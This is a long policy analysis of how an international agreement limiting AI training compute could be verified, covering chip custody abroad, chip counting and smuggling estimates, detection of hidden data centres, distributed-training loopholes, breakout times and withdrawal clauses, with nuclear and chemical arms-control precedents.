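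Rivals have accepted such arrangements before. Under the INF Treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to examine 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. States inspected each other 95% of the time in treaties between two states, and an international institution did the inspecting 47% of the time in treaties with more members.

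The data suggest that an agreement between just the United States and China would probably rely on mutual inspection, while a wider one would need its own inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. But the data only show what negotiators agreed to, not which kind of inspector was better at detecting cheating.

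They also found that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful protector. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. This would make an inspection more likely, though states would still have to decide what to do about its findings.

### Licences from several states

Mixed guards can't stop an army from seizing the building, but chips that need regular licences from abroad would stop working soon afterwards. The chips would have to withstand tampering by the host state, which no existing AI chip can do reliably.

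Splitting the keys among several states requires a rule for how many must agree. Suppose five states issue licences and each refuses on 1% of days because of an unrelated quarrel. If all five must sign, the chips stop on about 5% of days. If any four are enough, the chips stop on about 0.1% of days, but a host state with three allies can keep its chips running even if the fifth state refuses. Real quarrels would tend to involve several states at once, so these figures are too optimistic.

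With only two states, a license must require either both signatures or just one. If both are required, either state can shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, but if one is enough, each state can license its own chips.

### Putting the chips on foreign soil

A host state can't easily retake chips that are in another country. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 in *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a prediction, uses this idea for data centres built after a deal between the United States and China. Kokotajlo describes two safeguards, which the countries could use together:

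1. The chips need a regular code from the rival. If China stops sending codes, American chips stop working, and the reverse.
2. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal breaks down, China can seize the American sites and the United States can seize the Chinese ones.

Kokotajlo expects that staff would destroy their own chips before letting a rival capture them. The result would be the same, since neither side would have the new chips, and it would be less likely to start a major war than a missile strike on a data centre outside Washington. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that each country would send auditors to the other's sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that the chips could have cruder kill switches until the codes are technically ready.

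Under this arrangement, the machines would sit within reach of the rival's army instead of the owner's. American troops, for example, would have a hard time defending a data centre in Mongolia, whose only neighbours are China and Russia. This falls short of full custody because the owner would still run the machines as long as the deal lasted.

Under this arrangement, the new host states, Canada and Mongolia, could also shut down or seize the sites. Kokotajlo regards this power as part of what they would get in return for hosting, along with jobs and perhaps a share in the data centres, and would pick other countries if these two refused.

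### Would anyone agree to host them?

Critics of Plan A doubt that the politics would be so simple. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that host governments would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Zvi himself doesn't think this part of the plan is especially hard if the economics work out.

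Some evidence supports Zvi's view. Several countries already use cheap energy, fast permits and subsidies to attract data centres, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The larger obstacle may be US policy. In November 2026 President Trump promised a "tremendous tax" on AI companies that build abroad, as AM800 CKLW reported in *Trump ‘not allowing’ data centres outside U.S* (2026). Canada's government wants data centres so that it can rely less on foreign companies, which gives it little reason to invite Chinese ones.

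### Would a rival carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson's main doubt, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is about what happens after a violation. Davidson argues that a delay of a few days could be fatal, because the violator might finish its work, move the model elsewhere or send troops to defend the data centres. One remedy would be to bar the United States and others from any military presence in or near the countries that host their chips.

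Stopping a violation becomes harder when a third power is involved. If some European data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would need China's help to stop a European violation.

Even a state that could destroy its rival's chips in time might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects a strike in return. Under Plan A, expected retaliation could also deter a country from punishing a violation, because it would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed its rival's. If it did nothing, both sides would keep their chips, and their economies would depend on them more each year.

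China would have another reason to hesitate, because carrying out its threat would reduce its computing power from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. Forethought cites the plan's own projection that in 2040 China would have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. Each country would also keep older chips in storage, safe from destruction, but the United States would have ten times as many.

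Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems make the decision, so that a violation would lead to destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a software error could destroy much of the world economy.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost is meant to be high, so that states destroy chips only to prevent something even worse. He concedes that a country that thought the danger was modest could call the others' bluff and race ahead, but argues that even this would be better than the present course, because governments would have had years to study the risks first.

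The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling a dispute before the threats begin, so the two presidents would have to bargain their way out of each crisis. A government could also use its power over the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI than America's, it might gain from a quarrel in which both lost their data centres. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous. Plan A's team replied that it would welcome a better decision procedure and might work on one later.

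Siting chips abroad addresses the greatest weakness of custody at home, which is that the owner's army can take the chips back. But r, the chance of an effective response, is still as uncertain as before.

### What an inspection gives away

Inspections that show a state is complying may also make it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who see it as one reason arms control is so rare. The tradeoff is worst where permitted and forbidden work share a building, as they often do in AI.

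A verifier who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together for a large project, or which data centres work for its intelligence services. Even brief compliance reports could reveal when a company runs experiments if the verifier combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Because the data can be stored, a state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might infer from it.

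Daley describes a possible cycle. A state that fears spying shares less information, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis tools don't necessarily help, because they uncover more secrets as well as more violations.

Daley would design the checks to pass on only the information needed to judge compliance, and to let the inspected state confirm what data left the building. Researchers have done this in small trials, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

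Plan A instead gives up most secrecy about AI research. Developers would publish logs of what their research clusters were doing, while services for customers stayed private. According to 80,000 Hours, rival companies and governments could then spot a dangerous project almost at once, and they would have a strong incentive to look. But everyone would also learn everyone else's methods. Davidson worries that China, now behind, would have caught up by the time the deal collapsed.

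Ordinary users could lose privacy too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the taps needed to check inference would let governments read almost anything people do with AI. It adds that Plan A reserves only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that keep no data. Plan A's team answered that the plan would still work if much more compute were reserved for these services.

Treaties between two states offer some hope that rivals can accept being monitored. The Uppsala data contain 17 relevant clauses, all from such treaties and some dating from the Cold War. In ten of them, states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar surveillance, and the other seven banned concealment.

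### Military data centres

Even if custody of sealed chips reveals few military secrets, it exposes a state to coercion. A general might refuse to give a foreign government the off switch for a system that plans air defence. Harack and colleagues assume in their proposals that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it. They are less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons than on data centres, and expect only limited success with weapons even after five years of serious effort.

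Keeping civilian AI away from sensitive sites would let inspectors into most data centres without showing them military work. At the sensitive sites, which would be exempt from these inspections, an agreement might limit the number of chips and let inspectors count them without seeing what the chips are running.

How safe such an exemption would be depends on the training limit. With 1,000 exempt H100s, a state could reach the MIRI draft's limit in the same 29 days as any other operator, but would need 79 years to reach the limit in *A Narrow Path*, which is a thousand times higher. Under the higher limit, rivals could leave each other a fair number of secret chips without much risk of a forbidden training run. Under either limit, a state could still use those chips to run a banned model that someone had already trained.

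## How would anyone know that every chip has been counted?

When a state joins an agreement and hands over a list of its AI chips, the verifier has to check that the list is accurate and look for chips that aren't on it. Checking the list is fairly easy, but both monitoring and custody depend on finding undeclared chips, which is much harder.

Random sampling works for a worldwide list just as it does for spotting fake chips in a single hall. If 1% of the chips aren't where the list puts them, a verifier who checks 300 random entries has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, even if the list contains 20 million chips. If only 1,000 of the 20 million are missing, the verifier has to check about 60,000 entries for the same chance.

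This kind of check has already turned up a large discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it catalogued about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so are.

Sampling a state's list of declared chips can't reveal chips that were never declared. If a state left 200,000 chips off its list, inspectors could make all 300 visits, or even check every one of the 20 million entries, without finding a discrepancy.

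### How many AI chips are there?

If the verifier knew the world total, it could subtract the declared chips to find how many were undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten try a rough version of this with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. Of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

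Koopmanschap and Barten expect, without having done a count, that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show which building it is in. Epoch AI had identified the sites of just 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large data centres.

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips could be quite different. For example, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

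The total is also out of date, because it describes the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since reported that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock kept growing at that rate, it would now be about 50 million H100-equivalents.

Subtraction works only if the total is accurate, and this one is too rough. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most ranges is about twice the low end. The database leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Even a 5% error in a total of 20 million H100-equivalents would be a million, enough to hide dozens of large clusters.

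Governments could do much better, since manufacturers know what they have sold. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Baker and colleagues propose also asking the companies that supply data centres with other specialised equipment. But sales records can't trace a chip once it reaches a buyer who lies about where it went.

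Smuggling shows how many chips can get past that point. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. One totals the known allegations and scales them up to account for undetected cases, giving about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their likely sales, giving about 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely on guesses about what goes undetected. For the first, Epoch AI's central assumption is that only about a quarter of the smuggling is detected.

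Estimates of China's total chip stock are no more certain. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese users can access abroad, with confidence only to within a factor of ten.

### What a hidden data centre looks like

The other way to find undeclared chips is to search for the buildings that house them. A large data centre needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how much harder sites are to detect this way as they get smaller.

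| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of American businesses |

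Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. The evidence is a single piece of open research, a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the sample included, so it is hard to judge how reliable the program is above 10 megawatts. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a program that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about one time in 16.

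Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure shows what is possible and isn't a lower limit. Intelligence agencies may well be able to find smaller sites. But a limit in megawatts allows more computing each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that held 10,000 H100-equivalents could hold about 26,000 two years later.

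All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. A state could build underground, or generate its own electricity to keep the site out of the utility's records. Seismic sensors can detect vibration from underground cooling equipment, but they must be placed nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They think the search for hidden chips is the part of an agreement most likely to fail as compute limits get lower.

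### The search plan in the MIRI draft

In an appendix to the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues describe how states would look for chips, starting with the largest clusters because these could be used to break the rules fastest and are the easiest to find.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering such clusters | Methods rated very useful to a country's own authorities |
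|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments for chips, sting operations, black-market monitoring |

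For clusters below the largest size, the target dates for discovery closely match the time a cluster would need to reach the draft's limit. If the search went to plan, for example, a group with 100 hidden chips would be discovered just before it could finish a forbidden run. The last stage, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, would go on for two years under the appendix's timeline, despite the draft's 120-day deadline.

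The methods depend on the size of the cluster because small clusters leave few outward signs. Investigators looking for a large site can talk to researchers, hardware sellers and the technicians who maintain the cooling. They can also investigate unusual electricity use, which Scher and colleagues suggest might mean visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. For small clusters, the authorities would pose as buyers or sellers of illegal chips, watch the repair trade, and offer to buy chips, including broken ones, from their owners.

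A rival state has fewer options. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations as useless for international verification, because foreign agents can't easily run them on another country's territory. They rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful to a foreign verifier at every size down to 16 chips.

### Training spread over small clusters

The timetable treats each cluster as if it worked alone. Someone with many small clusters could combine them, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines how far this could go. In newer training methods that need little communication, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their changes. Normal internet connections can be enough.

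The copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes computing. Rahman's simulator multiplies the total computing by an efficiency factor to find how much a single data centre would need for the same run. In one scenario, 34 sites have an efficiency of 0.37, so nearly two-thirds of their computing is wasted.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested MIRI's draft treaty and found a serious gap. In about two years, two clusters, each small enough to escape registration, could pass 10^24 FLOP using hardware worth $1.6 million. Passing 10^25 FLOP would take 34 such clusters and $31 million of hardware, and passing 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion.

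The smaller scenarios are more believable. The largest published run of this kind, which trained a model called Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI draft's limit. Rahman took several of the efficiency estimates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the figures for thousands of sites extrapolate far beyond what was tested.

MIRI has responded by changing its definition of a cluster that owners must register. The old definition counted only computing speed, so it could miss a small cluster of older chips that are slow but have enough memory to hold a large model. The new one also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the change nearly doubles the cost of evasion and means evaders need five times as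 many sites. Rahman's later paper puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

The change doesn't affect the cheapest scenario, because clusters of 16 H100s are still within the limit. MIRI also argues that an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would inevitably talk. This argument is convincing for very large runs, but much less so for a run just above the draft's own limit. Suppose each site needs three people, and each person has a 1% chance of reporting the operation over two years. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 6% with two sites and 64% with 34 sites, and a report is practically certain with 625.

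Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. A registry that could check chips' locations scores somewhat better against states, partly because it would be a warning if many chips stopped responding at once. Monitoring internet traffic scores poorly against both, since the traffic is encrypted and its volume can be lower than that of an ordinary household connection. Surprise inspections help, but training can continue after losing a few sites, so inspectors would need to visit many suspected sites at once.

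### What 0.1% could do

*The Closing Window* points out that a regime can fail because of the absolute number of untracked chips, even if their share is tiny. Locating 99.9% of the world's 20 million chips would be far beyond anything Epoch AI has managed, and it would still leave 20,000 untracked.

The significance of 20,000 missing chips depends on their type. Running in one place at 40% of their rated speed, 20,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. If the 20,000 were a count of physical chips instead, the time would depend on the model. Nvidia's older A100s would need four and a half days, while Google's TPUv7 chips would need about 15 hours. An inventory therefore has to record the type of each chip as well as the number.

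The missing chips might be spread across many sites. In clusters of 16, they would fill 1,250. In Rahman's simulator, half that many sites would be enough to match the training computation of Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 Meta model that used 38 times the MIRI draft's limit. The simulated run takes about two years, which gives the authorities time to find some of the sites.

A higher limit makes the same gap far less dangerous. 20,000 H100-equivalents in one place would need about four years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the point at which the ban in *A Narrow Path* begins. The 660,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China could reach it in about six weeks if they were all in one place. An agreement with the higher limit could therefore tolerate a gap of 0.1% but not one of 3%. Under the MIRI draft, even 0.1% is too much if the chips are in one place, and no count is likely to be accurate enough to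 rule out a pair of small clusters.

### How consolidation affects the count

Moving chips into declared sites makes hidden ones easier to recognise once found, though it doesn't reveal where they are. While chips remain scattered among companies, universities and cloud providers, a cluster of 100 in an office building is not unusual. An inspector would have to find out who owned it, whether it was on the list and what it had been computing. After consolidation, its presence there would be enough to establish a violation.

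Consolidation also gives the verifier a baseline count. Once inspectors have recorded the chips at each site and guards control the entrances, later counts should change only when someone brings a chip in or takes one out, and both leave a record. If the authorities also track new production, they need to search the rest of the country thoroughly only once. Monitoring chips where they stand can in principle produce the same baseline, but guards would have to control many more entrances.

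Clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents would remain legal outside the declared sites, which would make a secret network of small clusters easier to hide. MIRI concedes that someone caught with one small part of such a network could deny doing anything forbidden. Lowering the limit would make these networks somewhat harder to hide, but inspectors would then have to search more homes, offices and laboratories.

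A larger problem is that owners would know about consolidation before it happened. An agreement between rivals would probably take months or years to negotiate, and *The Closing Window* warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. Companies might do the same on a smaller scale.

Export controls provide some evidence of how people react to restrictions on chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and attributes part of the increase to tighter American rules. The comparison isn't exact, since export controls deny chips to buyers, while consolidation would let owners keep their property and perhaps earn money from it. That would give honest owners less reason to cheat, but it wouldn't weaken the incentive for a government that wanted a secret reserve.

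Scher and colleagues would have states start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. On the first day, inspectors would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Negotiators could also require owners to account for every chip they had bought since a date well before the talks began. That would reveal whether chips had disappeared during the negotiations, provided someone had recorded the original sale.

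### Incomplete declarations in Iraq and Syria

Arms inspectors have faced the same difficulty. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research centre. Iraq was meanwhile working on a bomb with equipment it hadn't declared, some of it in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors' accounts of the declared material showed no sign of this work.

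Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme following the 1991 Gulf War, governments gave inspectors more power to investigate suspicious places, often with tips from intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. That is encouraging, but the system has faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undetected violation wouldn't appear in the record. Uranium and plutonium also emit radiation, which makes them easier to trace than chips.

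Syria's chemical weapons show that destroying everything on a list doesn't prove the list was complete. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy under international supervision. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons kept finding gaps in the declaration, and Syria amended it many times. In 2017 Syrian government forces used the nerve agent sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun. After the government fell in December 2024, the organisation said more than 100 sites might have been connected with the programme, far more than Syria had declared.

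Inspectors of AI chips should expect similar corrections, and some would fix honest mistakes. A large cloud company could easily lose track of a few hundred old servers. An agreement could give owners a period to correct their lists without punishment, which would encourage them to report mistakes before an inspector finds them.

### Destruction with and without witnesses

If inspectors watch a machine shred a chip, they can take it off the list and the count stays accurate, but if the owner destroys it alone, they have only the owner's word. In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical weapons and missiles, and then couldn't prove to UN inspectors how many it had destroyed. Doubts about the missing weapons lasted until the American invasion in 2003.

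Destruction by force can be even worse for the count. When Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, Iran had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to the level used in weapons. After the Israeli and American strikes, inspectors couldn't get into the damaged sites. In November the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium there, so it could no longer say how much lay under the rubble and how much Iran had moved.

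The same could happen with AI chips. The MIRI draft would allow military attacks on data centres as a last resort, and one condition for ending them is verified surrender or destruction of the chips. Suppose a strike hits a hall that held 100,000 chips. Satellite pictures might show a collapsed roof, but not whether the owner had removed 5,000 chips the week before or whether another 10,000 were still usable. Inspectors could sort through the wreckage if the host state let them in, but it may be unwilling to just after an attack. A good count from before the strike would at least set an upper limit on what was missing. But a government that expects to be bombed has a strong reason to move its chips first, so the threat alone may make the list unreliable.

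## How do consolidation and destruction change the time needed to rebuild?

A state that decides to break an agreement can't start a forbidden training run until it has working chips. How long that takes depends mostly on what the authorities did with its old ones. It takes no time if the chips are still running, but may take more than a decade if other states have destroyed them and dismantled the factories that could make replacements.

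### One cluster in five conditions

Suppose a state had 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about seven hours.

| Condition of the chips | Slowest step in getting them back | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Running under monitoring | Switching on the forbidden job | Minutes to hours |
| Sealed in place | Retaking the building | Days |
| Moved to guarded sites at home | Retaking the sites, then reinstalling the chips if the state wants them elsewhere | Days, or weeks with a move |
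| Moved abroad | Building new halls, if the state can get other chips | 4 to 12 months |
| Destroyed | Making new chips | Months if the factories still run, perhaps a decade or more if they don't |

The times for sealed and guarded chips are guesses, since nobody has ever retaken a data centre from foreign guards.

A rule that leaves chips in use adds nothing to the time needed to rebuild, however strict it is. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could pause progress by making companies spend all their computing power on inference. The government could introduce this rule quickly because it requires no new hardware, but a company that decided to ignore it could resume training the same day.

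Sealing adds days to the time needed to rebuild, and the custodian can add more by removing parts. New large power transformers can take two years or more to arrive, though a determined state could bring some from other sites.

A drawback of consolidating chips within a country is that it can shorten the time needed to rebuild. A state whose chips are scattered among universities and small companies would have to collect them before it could train a large model. If an agreement has gathered them into one powered and cooled building, a government that seizes the building gets a large cluster ready to use. The custodian can reduce this risk by keeping the connections between groups of chips slow, or by storing the chips uninstalled.

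A government that retakes a known site may want to move the chips before another state bombs them. Reinstalling them needn't take long. When xAI built its Colossus data centre in a former factory in Memphis in 2024, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. The whole project took 122 days.

If a state's chips have been moved abroad, it needs new chips and somewhere to put them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site, which would draw about ten times the power that 100,000 H100s need, would take 12 months. Both figures assume that the builder can get the chips. A state that kept its data centre buildings after the chips left could skip most of the construction, so an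 agreement that moves chips abroad should also deal with the empty buildings.

### Destroying every chip

Suppose all countries destroyed their AI chips tomorrow but left the factories alone. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and kept doing so, the factories would replace the whole stock in about nine months.

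To see why, call current sales s per month. With steady doubling every nine months, the total sold so far is

9s / ln 2 ≈ 13s,

or 13 months of sales at today's rate. Over the next nine months the monthly rate doubles from s to 2s, and the factories sell another 13s. Sales grew even faster in 2023, and owners have retired some old chips, so the real stock is smaller than this formula suggests and the factories would replace it slightly sooner.

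The result depends almost entirely on what the factories do afterwards.

| Factory output after the destruction | Time to replace today's stock |
|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every nine months | 9 months |
| Stays at today's level | 13 months |
| Falls to half of today's level | 26 months |
| Falls to a tenth | About 11 years |
| Stops | Until someone rebuilds the factories |

A violator would need only enough chips for the 100,000-chip cluster, not a replacement for the whole stock. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents, as last year's growth would imply, factories make nearly 4 million a month and would produce 100,000 in less than a day. The violator would still have to buy, seize or smuggle the chips and then install them, so the delay would be weeks or months. Even so, destroying chips without controlling production would delay a violator very little for its cost.

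### Controlling the factories

Chip production is easier to control than chips already in use because few companies can produce chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to a commentary in Mint by three Berkeley professors. The essay *we need a hardware moratorium now* argues that it is easy to hide a data centre and hard to hide a chip factory. Large data centres are harder to hide than the essay suggests, but chip factories are harder still.

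Factories would also be hard to replace. *systematically dismantle the ai compute*, an essay that advocates dismantling AI compute, points out that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips. The knowledge is spread across the company, which helps explain why Chinese competitors haven't been able to copy it through industrial espionage. If TSMC's staff dispersed, a state that had kept some of the machines might take years to get them working well.

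Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding both the chips and the industry might take a decade or more, but they don't show a calculation. China has tried for years to make every part of the supply chain at home and still needs components from abroad, which gives the estimate some support. However, a country rebuilding an industry it once had would employ people who had done the work before. States would also have to dismantle Samsung's and Intel's advanced factories, since the two companies may be only a few years behind TSMC.

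This would be extremely disruptive because the same factories make chips for phones and ordinary computers. If states left the factories open to make those chips, the host country could probably switch some of them to AI chips within months, using existing designs. The decade-long rebuilding time therefore applies only if the world also gives up its most advanced phones and computers, or reliably guards the factories that make their chips.

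Inspection is a cheaper alternative. Inspectors can tell AI chips from phone chips fairly easily, partly because AI chips come with large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, a market that two or three companies dominate. Under Plan A, chip factories and their customers would have to register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten compares this to American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs only about $14 for a month's supply. It guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

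The comparison with controlled medicines is a good answer to the complaint that such rules would need a police state. It is less reassuring about leaks, because those medicines still reach the black market. If newly made chips leaked at the rate that chips have leaked into China, a violator would soon have a large cluster.

Rules on manufacturing equipment need to be stricter than rules on chips. A country could join an agreement, build a chip industry as a member and then leave. Its chips would be out of date within a few years, but its factories could keep making new ones.

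### When a state wants to leave

Scher and colleagues let existing chips remain partly to make their agreement politically possible, and they admit they may not have found the best balance between drawbacks and benefits. This makes the rules on withdrawal more important, because a member that leaves with its chips does not need to rebuild its stock.

Many arms control treaties let a member leave after giving notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences required six. In both, a state must explain which extraordinary events made it leave. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement. That would be fairly short, since 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require at least four months.

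Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The scenario doesn't cover what a departing member might do with its own chips. If those chips were running when the member gave notice, it could spend the four months preparing and finish a 10^24 FLOP run on its first day outside the agreement.

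Article I of the MIRI draft deals with part of this problem. It allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state that left would lose its right to keep them. In practice, someone would have to remove or disable the chips before the departure took effect. This would be fairly easy if the chips were already in custody or abroad, but inspectors who only monitored them would have to ask the departing government to hand them over.

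North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea continued its bomb programme. An AI agreement could prevent this by restarting the full notice period after any suspension.

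Leaving out an exit clause might not keep members in the treaty either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may sometimes leave because of a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members could count as such a change.

### Breakout time in the Iran deal

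The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows how negotiators can design an agreement around a chosen warning time. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The negotiators wanted to lengthen this to at least a year, so that other countries would have time to notice and respond. The target covered only the time needed to produce the uranium, and building a working weapon would take longer.

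They reached it by limiting both the machines and the material. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. Making material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, and each of these old centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year. The breakout time was therefore about

5,000 / (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 years,

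or 13 months. Iran could keep a small stock of slightly enriched uranium, which would have shortened this somewhat.

The deal also treated different equipment and material in different ways. Iran stored its surplus centrifuges at home under IAEA monitoring, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. These steps correspond to sealing AI chips, moving them abroad and destroying them.

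President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. It reinstalled centrifuges, built better ones and enriched more uranium. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State put the breakout time at one or two weeks. The year of warning lasted only while Iran kept to the limits, and it was useful only if other countries acted when Iran broke them.

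### A target of two to three years for AI

In September 2026, an essay published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit proposed applying the same idea to AI. It would set the rules so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from permitted AI to a dangerous system, meaning one that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological weapons attack. The target is long because an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

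Chips would be like centrifuges, and model weights like enriched uranium. A state that started with a better model would need fewer chips to reach the dangerous level in the same time. The essay therefore suggests deleting the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos, and limiting how many chips anyone may hold. Other states couldn't verify that no copies survived, and even a perfect deletion would have limited effect because published models would still be available.

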